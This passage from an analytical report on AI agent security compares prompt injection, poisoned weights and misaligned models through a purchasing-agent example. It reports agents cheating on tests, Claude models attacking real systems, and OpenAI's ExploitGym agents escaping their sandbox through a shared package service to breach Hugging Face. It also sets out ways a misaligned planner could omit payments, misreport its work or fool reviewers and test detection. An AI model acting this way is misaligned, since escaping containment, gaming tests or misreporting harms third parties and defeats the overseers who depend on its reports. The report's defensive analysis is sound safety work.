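The difference affects how much harm a given error rate implies. Suppose the carton company has 999 invoices for $1,000 and one for $400,000, with no limits on payments. A model that misdirects one invoice at random loses the company $1,399 on average, while a model that waits for the largest invoice loses it $400,000. Both have an error rate of 0.1%, so the company can't tell from the rate alone which kind of model it has.

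Most of the evidence on cheating fits a narrower explanation, which is that training has rewarded models for completing tasks and they take this too far. Vaid's agents often copied cheats even when the record labelled them as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A model trying to avoid attention would probably not do this. Instructions mattered too. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy.

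Anthropic looked for deeper motives after Claude models broke into real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described what it was doing as a simulation.

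Anthropic at first accepted that description and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later decided that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. Its researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points with edited evidence. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

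Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no sign of coordination between agents, attempts to evade oversight or goals beyond the assigned task. Mythos 5 stopped when it had clear evidence that the outsiders were real, which supports this reading, because a model that wanted to harm them would have had no reason to stop.

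This evidence isn't conclusive. A model with a hidden aim might also stop when it was sure that the stakes were real and somebody was watching. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it no outside observer would see its answers, which is at least concerning. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, though it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not detected misalignment this severe.

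Learning to cheat may also lead a model to worse behaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper on an experimental model that learned to cheat in real coding environments. The model then hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. Because this was a deliberate experiment, it shows that cheating can lead to such behaviour, but not that it has done so in released models. Cooperation with malicious actors would be a particular problem for a company that planned separately for fraudsters and misaligned models.

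A high cheating rate is therefore a good reason to avoid a model, but weak evidence that it has a lasting hostile aim. A low rate is also weak evidence against such an aim, since a model waiting for a better time to act would probably behave well on a test. Control research is useful partly because it doesn't have to determine whether the model has such an aim. A model pursuing a narrow aim can also do serious damage, as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident showed.

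Developers have begun to add safeguards that work regardless of the model's motives. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes a classifier that watches for models aggressively probing a test environment, trying to escape it, or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

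### Poisoned models

A poisoned model falls between the two kinds of adversary. An outsider causes the fault by tampering, but the fault is in the weights, so every copy of the model has it. As in the carton fraud, the person behind it has a purpose and must benefit somehow. A backdoor that redirects payments is of little use to a fraudster unless the money reaches an account they can use, so a gateway that pays only registered accounts still helps.

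The attacker has to choose the backdoor's behaviour in advance, perhaps without knowing which companies will use the model or what safeguards they have. But the backdoor can be almost impossible to find by trial and error. Suppose it responds to one order code of eight letters and digits. There are 36⁸ such codes, or about 2.8 trillion, so a company that tested a million different codes at random would have about a one in 2.8 million chance of finding the right one.

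Poisoning can also cause a more general fault. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating 1% to 5% of the data was enough to make a model dishonest in other areas. Such a model has no secret code to find, and it could look to the company just like one that became misaligned by accident.

The cause of the compromise starts to matter when the company chooses a replacement. If someone swapped the model file after its release, the file's hash won't match the one the developer published, and a fresh copy solves the problem. If the training data was poisoned, the hash will match, because the developer unknowingly released the poisoned model. The company then needs a model trained without that data, and a newer version from the same developer may have been trained on it too.

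## How did isolation fail in the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident?

In the summer of 2026, to measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI turned off many of the safeguards it normally puts around them. It relied on an isolated environment to contain them, which is close to what engineers recommend when they assume a model is compromised. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents escaped, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and datasets), and later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

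### The intended isolation

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a software flaw. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Others, which did most of the damage, ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Isolation failed because the restrictions did not fully cover an internal service that the agents shared. Each agent worked in its own container with no direct connection to the internet, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. They could install software packages only through the shared service, which OpenAI hosted. OpenAI (2026) called this setup "a highly isolated environment" in its first public statement. The agents used the service both to communicate and to reach the internet.

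OpenAI had considered the risk of unauthorised network activity. According to its technical report, the controls balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. The company had not planned for a large group of agents that would attack the environment itself.

### From the first signs to the report

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
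|---|---|---|
| May | Began to communicate during training, and reached the internet by 26 May | An internal team saw signs of both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Used the service so heavily that it crashed | OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
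| 8–13 July | Regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert, stopped the runs, found the link to Hugging Face and announced it |
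| 26 August | | OpenAI published its technical report |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for several internal systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model behind it. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff then used an open-weight model on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

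OpenAI also invited outside researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main unauthorised channel and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other.

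The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

Training had probably encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI found cases where models earned rewards after exploiting flaws in their training environment, and such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway, while some refused.

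### Which principles failed

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the failure to gaps in complete mediation, least privilege and control over information flow. The evidence for the gap in complete mediation is unusually clear. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the shared service, a path the block did not cover.

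The service was also a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It had internet access for fetching packages, which the agents lacked, and it used that access on their behalf. The carton company would make the same mistake if it blocked its purchasing agent's internet access but left the agent connected to an internal program that could reach any website.

Least privilege failed because the agents obtained much broader access than they needed to get packages. Many workloads also shared one credential for the service, which would have made it harder to tell agents apart or shut one out. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. That tool belongs to the trusted computing base, so an agent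 under test should have had no route to its credentials.

Separation between runs failed because the shared service kept what agents wrote to it. An agent that discovered a credential could pass it to hundreds of others, and Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the service.

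A limit set for each agent would therefore have greatly underestimated the blast radius. Removing the internal service doesn't remove every channel between agents either. Fortune (2026) reported a separate case in which OpenAI's agents used a public wiki to share tips for cheating on evaluations.

### Why early warnings did not stop the work

In late May, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI noticed their unauthorised communication and internet access. These were the most important signs of the problem, but the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the agents' channel or understand its significance.

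Responders to the 27 June alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that agents were using the shared service to communicate and to move through the network. They still advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

On 5 July, responders temporarily stopped the activity by taking the service offline, revoking the agents' credentials and blocking the known route to administrator rights. These were sensible repairs for a software flaw, but the models still had the same tasks and the same tendency to look for ways out. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents were using it to reach the internet again.

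About three weeks passed between the June alert and the final halt on 19 July, with only a short break for repairs, and all of that time counts in the blast-radius calculation. Better detection alone might not have shortened that period, because the responders had already found the cause in June.

It is less clear whether the on-call staff had the authority to halt the run and chose not to, or could only advise. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests responsibility was unclear before. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in governance as well as monitoring. At the carton company, an alert about strange payments would be of little use if the clerk who received it had to find a director before freezing the account. The payment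 gateway could instead freeze the agent's payments first and let the clerk release them.

The account of these warnings comes from OpenAI. Its agreement with the outside investigators covered 26 June to 13 July, and they looked mainly at the period from 7 July. They did not assess OpenAI's response or check its technical report. They had only six days on site to examine more than 70,000 messages and files, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

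### What OpenAI's replays can show

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often models compromise infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models run with the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) that customers get. The technical report calls these experiments preliminary.

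The drop suggests the behaviour depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up the models. It also fits the view that the models pushed too hard to finish a task and had no lasting goal of causing harm. But it provides little evidence about containment, because a system prompt works only if the model follows it.

A hundredfold drop may also leave a serious risk when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If it applied directly to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would remain. They would have fewer discoveries to share and might have got nowhere. But one agent found the Hugging Face user credentials and another took the first step into the company's servers, so a small number could still be enough.

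OpenAI also ran its newer safeguards on records of the incident. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI's current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI had such monitoring before July but did not use it on these evaluations.

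A replay of this type can show that a monitor recognises past behaviour, but not what the agents would have tried next if the reviewer had blocked them, or whether staff would have acted on the alert. OpenAI had also used findings from its investigation to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, so the monitoring probably performed better here than it would on an unfamiliar incident. The June alert came two weeks before the breach, so an extra day's warning would have helped only if somebody had used it to stop the run.

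### Quarantined weights and the 30-minute rule

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, it had shut down the workloads it had identified for the research model's family and locked down the weights. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began to change the encryption keys. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

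To strengthen the isolation that had failed, OpenAI removed the shared service from its research sandboxes and required virtual machines for high-risk code. It also put two independent layers of network restrictions around that code, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster, so that a single flaw should no longer open a path to the internet. OpenAI now requires monitoring the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

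The 30-minute rule addresses the failure to act in June, when the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. When a severe alert reaches the responders, they now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert.

On 19 July, such a rule could have triggered a pause more than two hours before the agents stole the credentials they used to read the 956 secrets. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. If the rule had applied to that alert, the pause would have come at 12:33. The agents stole the credentials at 14:43, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

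A pause within 30 minutes could have prevented most of the later intrusion, but not necessarily the loss of the first production credentials. On 11 July, agents shared those credentials with the group only 26 minutes after confidential data first leaked from a Hugging Face server.

### Can any sandbox hold an able model?

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months and, with the same motivations, will keep looking for holes. She wants developers and governments to agree on standards for training models that aren't motivated to cheat.

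The incident supports this objection. The agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer knew about, and the July repairs lasted less than two days. Two agents independently took control of the virtual machine containing their sandboxes. The tester Schneier quoted had a similar result with an off-the-shelf virtual machine.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the isolation was incomplete, so its failure doesn't show that containment is inherently ineffective. The direct network block held on 9 July, which supports this reply. So does the agents' escape through a large, general-purpose service, the kind of component that Anderson's 1972 study considered too big to test fully. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) takes a position between the two, calling the incident "a major security failure" but arguing that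 its implications extend well beyond one company.

The reply is convincing about this incident, but people could say the same after any escape, because every escape uses some gap. To answer Cotra, engineers would need to show that they can build a complete boundary and keep it complete as the system changes and models improve. The incident didn't test such a boundary, so it doesn't show whether one would hold.

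The answer probably also depends on what the agent needs to do. The ExploitGym agents could run any code they wrote, needed outside software and were told to find security flaws. A purchasing agent that only sends order numbers to a small payment gateway needs none of this, so giving it a more capable model adds few new ways to attack. Cotra's objection is much stronger for agents that write and run code, and a company using them should expect its sandbox to fail eventually. The company should decide in advance who will stop the agents, and keep important credentials and monitoring tools where the agents can't reach them.

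## Which safeguards work against both an outside attacker and a misaligned model?

OpenAI's direct network block stopped one of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. No outside attacker was directing those agents, but the block would have stopped a hijacked agent too. Searching the agents' inputs for a malicious email would not have helped, because nobody had sent one. The carton company can judge its own safeguards by asking whether each would still work if the fault were in the model's weights.

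| Safeguard | Prompt injection | Poisoned model | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | Strong if the harmful value comes from labelled text | Weak if the value comes from the weights | Weak |
| Checks on tool calls | Strong against forbidden actions | Strong against forbidden actions | Strong against forbidden actions, but the model may know the rules and keep within them |
| Sandbox | Strong if it has no gaps | Strong if it has no gaps | Strong if it has no gaps, but the model can keep looking for one |
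| Credential revocation | Stops further harm | Stops further harm if it covers every copy | Stops further harm if it covers every copy |
| Fresh restart | Removes the fault if no hostile text survives | Leaves the fault | Leaves the fault |
| Second model as reviewer | Useful if it reads a different source | Useful if it doesn't share the poisoned data | Useful if it doesn't share the fault |
| Testing before release | Measures resistance to the attacks tried | Misses a rare trigger | Unreliable if the model recognises tests |
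| Human approval | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Outside logs | Can identify the hostile text | Show the actions but perhaps not the cause | Show the actions but perhaps not the cause |
| Rollback | Starts from the hostile text | Starts from the model's installation | Starts from the model's installation |
| Withdrawal of the model | Seldom helps | Removes the fault if the replacement is clean | Removes the fault if the replacement doesn't share it |

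Few experiments have tried the same safeguard against all three threats, so much of this comparison rests on reasoning about how each safeguard works.

### Labels, checks and sandboxes

Suppose the payment gateway refuses any account number that came from an email. If a fraudster emails an invoice, the account number in it is labeled "untrusted" and the gateway blocks the payment. But a poisoned model could produce the same number from its weights. In a system like CaMeL, the planning model could write that number into its program, and the payment would go through if the designers treat everything in the program as trusted.

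Listing the sources the gateway accepts is safer than listing the ones it rejects. If account numbers must come from the supplier register, the gateway refuses both a number taken from an email and one the model produced from its own weights.

Even that policy does little when a harmful choice uses only genuine data. A misaligned agent could pay one supplier's invoices early and leave another's until the last day, with every account number and amount genuine and correctly labelled. Willison and Bista's rule, which David C recommends, has a similar limit, because a model working only from the purchasing manager's request keeps all of the manager's privileges.

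Fixed checks on tool calls work against both a hijacked model and a misaligned one, as long as the model's output can't change the rule or the facts the rule depends on. A cap of €10,000 a day, for example, applies equally to both. But a fraudster usually has to break a rule to get the money, while a misaligned model may be able to pursue its aim entirely through permitted actions.

Sandboxes also restrict the model's actions, but a misaligned model may test them harder than an outside attacker would. An attacker has to guess what lies beyond the sandbox and tell the model what to do there in a few lines of text, while a misaligned model can explore for itself over many sessions. Copies with the same aim can also build on each other's discoveries if they share a channel, as the agents in the OpenAI incident did through the shared package service.

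### What a misaligned planner could do under CapLite

CapLite fixes its list of writes before any model reads an email, and ordinary code then refuses any recipient or amount that the user didn't state or confirm. Xu and colleagues designed it against prompt injection, so they treat tool results as hostile but trust the user, the request and the tools' documentation. They didn't test a misaligned planner, but their guarantees hold whatever the model does, so we can work out what such a planner could achieve.

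Suppose the manager types "Pay $8,400 to the carton supplier, account 55201187, for invoice 20417, and email them to confirm", and includes the supplier's email address. If the planner tries to pay a fraudster's account instead, even one whose number it has memorised, the code blocks the payment unless the manager confirms it, because that account number isn't in the request.

The planner can leave the payment out, though. CapLite checks the calls that the planner lists but doesn't require any particular call. The same model writes the final answer, so it could falsely report to the manager that it had paid the invoice. It could also make the missed payment look like a technical problem. CapLite stops all remaining writes after the first refusal or tool error, so the planner could precede the payment with a call that is bound to fail.

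Because the code doesn't check what a stated number means, the planner could apparently use the invoice number as the amount and pay $20,417. It could also repeat the payment, since the list can hold up to ten calls. If it used nine calls to pay $8,400 each and one to send an email, the supplier would receive $67,200 too much. An honest supplier would probably return the excess, but the company would be short of cash until then.

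The email gives the model more freedom, because CapLite doesn't restrict free text. The model could look up what the company pays its other suppliers and put those prices in the confirmation. Or it could ask the carton supplier to send future refunds to a new account. Both emails would pass, because they would go to the recipient the manager named.

The carton company could close most of these gaps with rules that CapLite doesn't have. Its gateway could take the amount from the order and block a second payment on the same invoice. Confirmations could use a fixed template, so that the model writes none of the text. Ordinary software could find omitted payments by comparing overdue invoices with the bank statement every night. An audit of the rules alone would miss them, because an omitted payment breaks no rule. Xu and colleagues ran such an audit on the logs of 25,452 CapLite runs, using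 a separate program to recalculate what each request allowed, and found no violation.

If a poisoned model has a backdoor that responds to a code in a supplier's email, the code can't affect the list of writes, because the planner never receives the email. The code can still affect the text of messages and the final answer. If the manager copies the code into the request, the planner receives it too.

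### Restart the agent or withdraw the model?

When staff find a bad payment, they can revoke the agent's credentials before they know the cause. What they should do next depends on the cause. If a supplier's email misled the model, staff can remove the hostile text and start again with the same model. Replacing the model would be expensive and might not help, because the new one would read the same inbox.

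A restart doesn't remove a fault in the weights. The restarted agent may behave better for a while, because context affects how often a fault appears, as it did in Vaid's experiments on cheating. Suppose a faulty model misdirects one invoice in 100 at random. After a restart, it has a 37% chance of processing the next 100 invoices correctly (0.99^100). Staff would need to see 299 consecutive correct invoices to rule out that error rate with 95% confidence, and no number of small, correct payments would rule out a model that misdirects only large ones.

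Staff can learn more by repeating the task in a closed test system without the suspicious email. If the model still produces the wrong account number, the email wasn't the cause. If it doesn't, the email probably was, but it might have contained a backdoor's trigger instead of an instruction. To help tell which, staff can run the task again, keeping the invoice's order code and layout and removing only the account number and the lines about the new bank account. If the model still produces the fraudster's number, it must have got it from somewhere else.

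If the problem is in the weights, every agent that runs on them has to be withdrawn, including those that have done nothing wrong so far. A company that rents its model can only stop using it, while a developer can lock the weights away, as OpenAI did in July. While the cause is unknown, a model from another developer is a safer replacement than a newer version from the same one, which may have learned from the same poisoned data or badly designed rewards.

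Rollback also becomes much harder. If the company installed the model a year ago and keeps backups for 90 days, it has no backup from before the fault. Staff would have to rebuild doubtful records from sources that the agent couldn't write to, such as bank statements and the suppliers' own accounts.

Outside logs are useful in every case, but the baseline staff should compare them with depends on the threat. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, and knowing what normal operation looks like. Comparing the logs with the agent's past behaviour works well against a fraudster whose attack interrupts months of ordinary payments. If the model was misaligned from its first day, however, its past behaviour already includes the misbehaviour. A better baseline would then be what the company's clerks paid before the agent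 arrived, or what a different model does with the same invoices.

### Three reviewers with the same fault

A second model can review each payment before the gateway sends it. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of bad payments. If three reviewers each miss 10%, any one of them can block a payment, and their mistakes are independent, then the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

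But three copies of one model may all miss the same payments, and then 10% still get through. Real reviewers usually fall somewhere in between. Let *c* be the share of bad payments that every reviewer misses because of a shared fault, and *q* the chance that a reviewer misses any other bad payment. Three reviewers together then miss

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³

The table below applies this to 1,000 bad payments, with *q* set so that each reviewer still misses 100 of them.

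| Missed because of a shared fault | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by all of three | Missed by all of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 11 | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

As more reviewers are added, even a small fault they all share soon causes most of the misses. If the fault covers only 10 payments in 1,000, three reviewers miss 11 times as many payments as three independent reviewers would, and adding seven more hardly helps. Extra reviewers also block more genuine payments. If each wrongly blocks 2% of them, and these mistakes are independent, three reviewers together block 5.9%.

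Reviewers can share a fault because they read the same evidence. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this with 12 reviewers of supplier payments. Each reviewer was one of four small open-weight models checking payments against one of three records: the invoice email, the company's own supplier record or the supplier's web portal. Every attack that reliably got a reviewer to approve a fraud worked through the record that reviewer read, and fooled only reviewers of that record. A forged invoice could therefore fool all four models when they read it, but not when they read either of the other records.

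This suggests counting records instead of votes. In Zanolini's test on new data, a rule that required approvals based on at least two records blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that only counted votes was equally safe but blocked 7.4%.

The experiment is also relevant to misalignment, because one of its attackers controlled the agent and could write any justification for a payment. No justification made the reviewer it targeted approve more than 8.3% of the frauds used to develop the attacks. Justifications were much better at getting small models to refuse correct payments, for instance by falsely claiming that the supplier was under investigation. Three frontier models ignored these justifications in all but one case. Among the small models, one justification left approvals only from reviewers who had read a single record, so the two-record rule would have blocked a correct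 payment. Adding an ordinary program that compares the payment with the supplier record fixed this for the attacks in the study, because the wording of a justification cannot change the program's result.

Zanolini's reviewers were honest models that an attacker tried to fool. If the reviewers themselves were misaligned, two copies of one model could read different records and still approve the same fraud. The carton company would therefore need approvals from different models as well as different records. Buying from two developers helps, but doesn't guarantee independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes coincide more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and also when they are more accurate, so the most accurate reviewers may be among the least independent.

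It makes sense to have a clerk approve large payments, because a clerk doesn't share a fault in the model's weights. But a clerk who checks only the invoice can be fooled by the same forgery as the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the "human weak link" among its security principles, and applies it to users who approve the wrong thing, administrators who write loose policies, and developers who make mistakes in the checks. Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command less often after they had seen many prompts, so a misaligned model that could count its requests might save the harmful one for late in the session.

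### What a test shows if the model recognises it

The carton company could test a model on invented invoices before giving it access to the bank, but the results are a guide to real use only if the model behaves similarly in both. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored highest in its family. Models can therefore often recognize a test when asked, but these results don't show whether they behave differently because of it.

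Some evidence suggests that a recent model cheats less when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that tempts models to cheat. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, a company whose tests were all easy for the model to recognise could underestimate this kind of cheating by a factor of almost five.

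Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests and in similar real work, when the agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose and a wrong one shifted the results in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed something about the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test.

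Developers are finding it hard to account for this. Anthropic's researchers examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states during its alignment audit, and in 43% of transcripts they found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5 was 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without those estimates, readers can't tell whether to adjust the audit's results up or down. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

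More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which developers remove identifying details from real conversations in a recent deployment, then replay those conversations with the new model. The carton company could similarly give a new model last month's invoices and compare its proposed payments with those staff made.

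But tests have to be harmless, so a capable model might be able to tell them from real work. When a test has the model "pay" last month's invoices, for example, no money moves, and the model might look for signs such as a missing bank reference. A model that misbehaved only when it was sure the money was real would pass every harmless test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with adversarial audits and with monitoring during training and use, and acknowledges that each method has limitations.

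Tests are most informative about prompt injection, because the tester can try the same texts an attacker would use. A model may still resist an instruction hidden in an invoice more often when the input looks like a test than it would in deployment. A bad result is useful under any of the three threats, because it shows that the model can take the harmful action in at least one situation.

### Monitoring the model's reasoning

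Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read it for signs of trouble. This could warn staff before the first bad tool call. It could also point to the cause, since a hijacked model might mention the instructions it found in an email, while a misaligned one might describe a plan that nobody had given it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in this kind of monitoring alongside other safeguards, but warns that it will miss some misbehaviour and might not remain possible.

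More recent work supports the warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how much they can control what they write. Base models that predict text better can do more unwritten reasoning, and so can models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over what they write. The measures of both abilities are imperfect, but OpenAI's researchers expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

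The carton company should therefore treat alarming reasoning as a reason to stop the agent, but shouldn't treat innocent reasoning as permission to pay. This matters most for misalignment, because a misaligned model might leave its plan out of its written reasoning without being asked, while a fraudster would need the model to comply with a request to do so. The gateway's checks don't use the reasoning, so they work equally well whether or not it is honest.

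### Is one outside boundary enough?

If checks on actions work whatever the cause of the misbehavior, perhaps the company doesn't need to distinguish between fraudsters and misaligned models. It could put one boundary around the agent and make every action pass through it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* comes close to this view. The argument is strong for a purchasing agent, because a gateway that pays only registered accounts, takes amounts from orders and caps the daily total would prevent most of the losses under any of the three threats.

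However, the boundary enforces only the written policy, which can miss what the company wants. This gap may not matter much against an outside attacker, because most of what a fraudster wants is easy to prohibit. But a misaligned model may cause harm by doing permitted things badly, such as favouring one supplier whenever a delivery record is unclear. To detect that, the company needs to look at patterns over months, for example by having a clerk redo a random sample of the agent's decisions.

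An agent can also cause harm through advice, without taking any action that the gateway could check. For example, it might advise the manager to drop a reliable supplier, and the manager would then carry out the decision. A misaligned model could give this advice on its own, or a fraudster could cause it to do so with a hidden instruction. The usual remedy is for the manager to check important advice against a source that the agent didn't write.

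The boundary's independence also depends on the people and tools that build it. Suppose the company's engineers use the purchasing agent's own model to write the gateway's code and draft its rules. An emailed instruction that misleads the agent wouldn't change that code, so the gateway would still stop the fraud. But a fault in the model's weights could affect both the agent that requests a payment and the code that approves it. A company worried about misalignment should have people, or at least a different developer's model, review that code before it goes into use.
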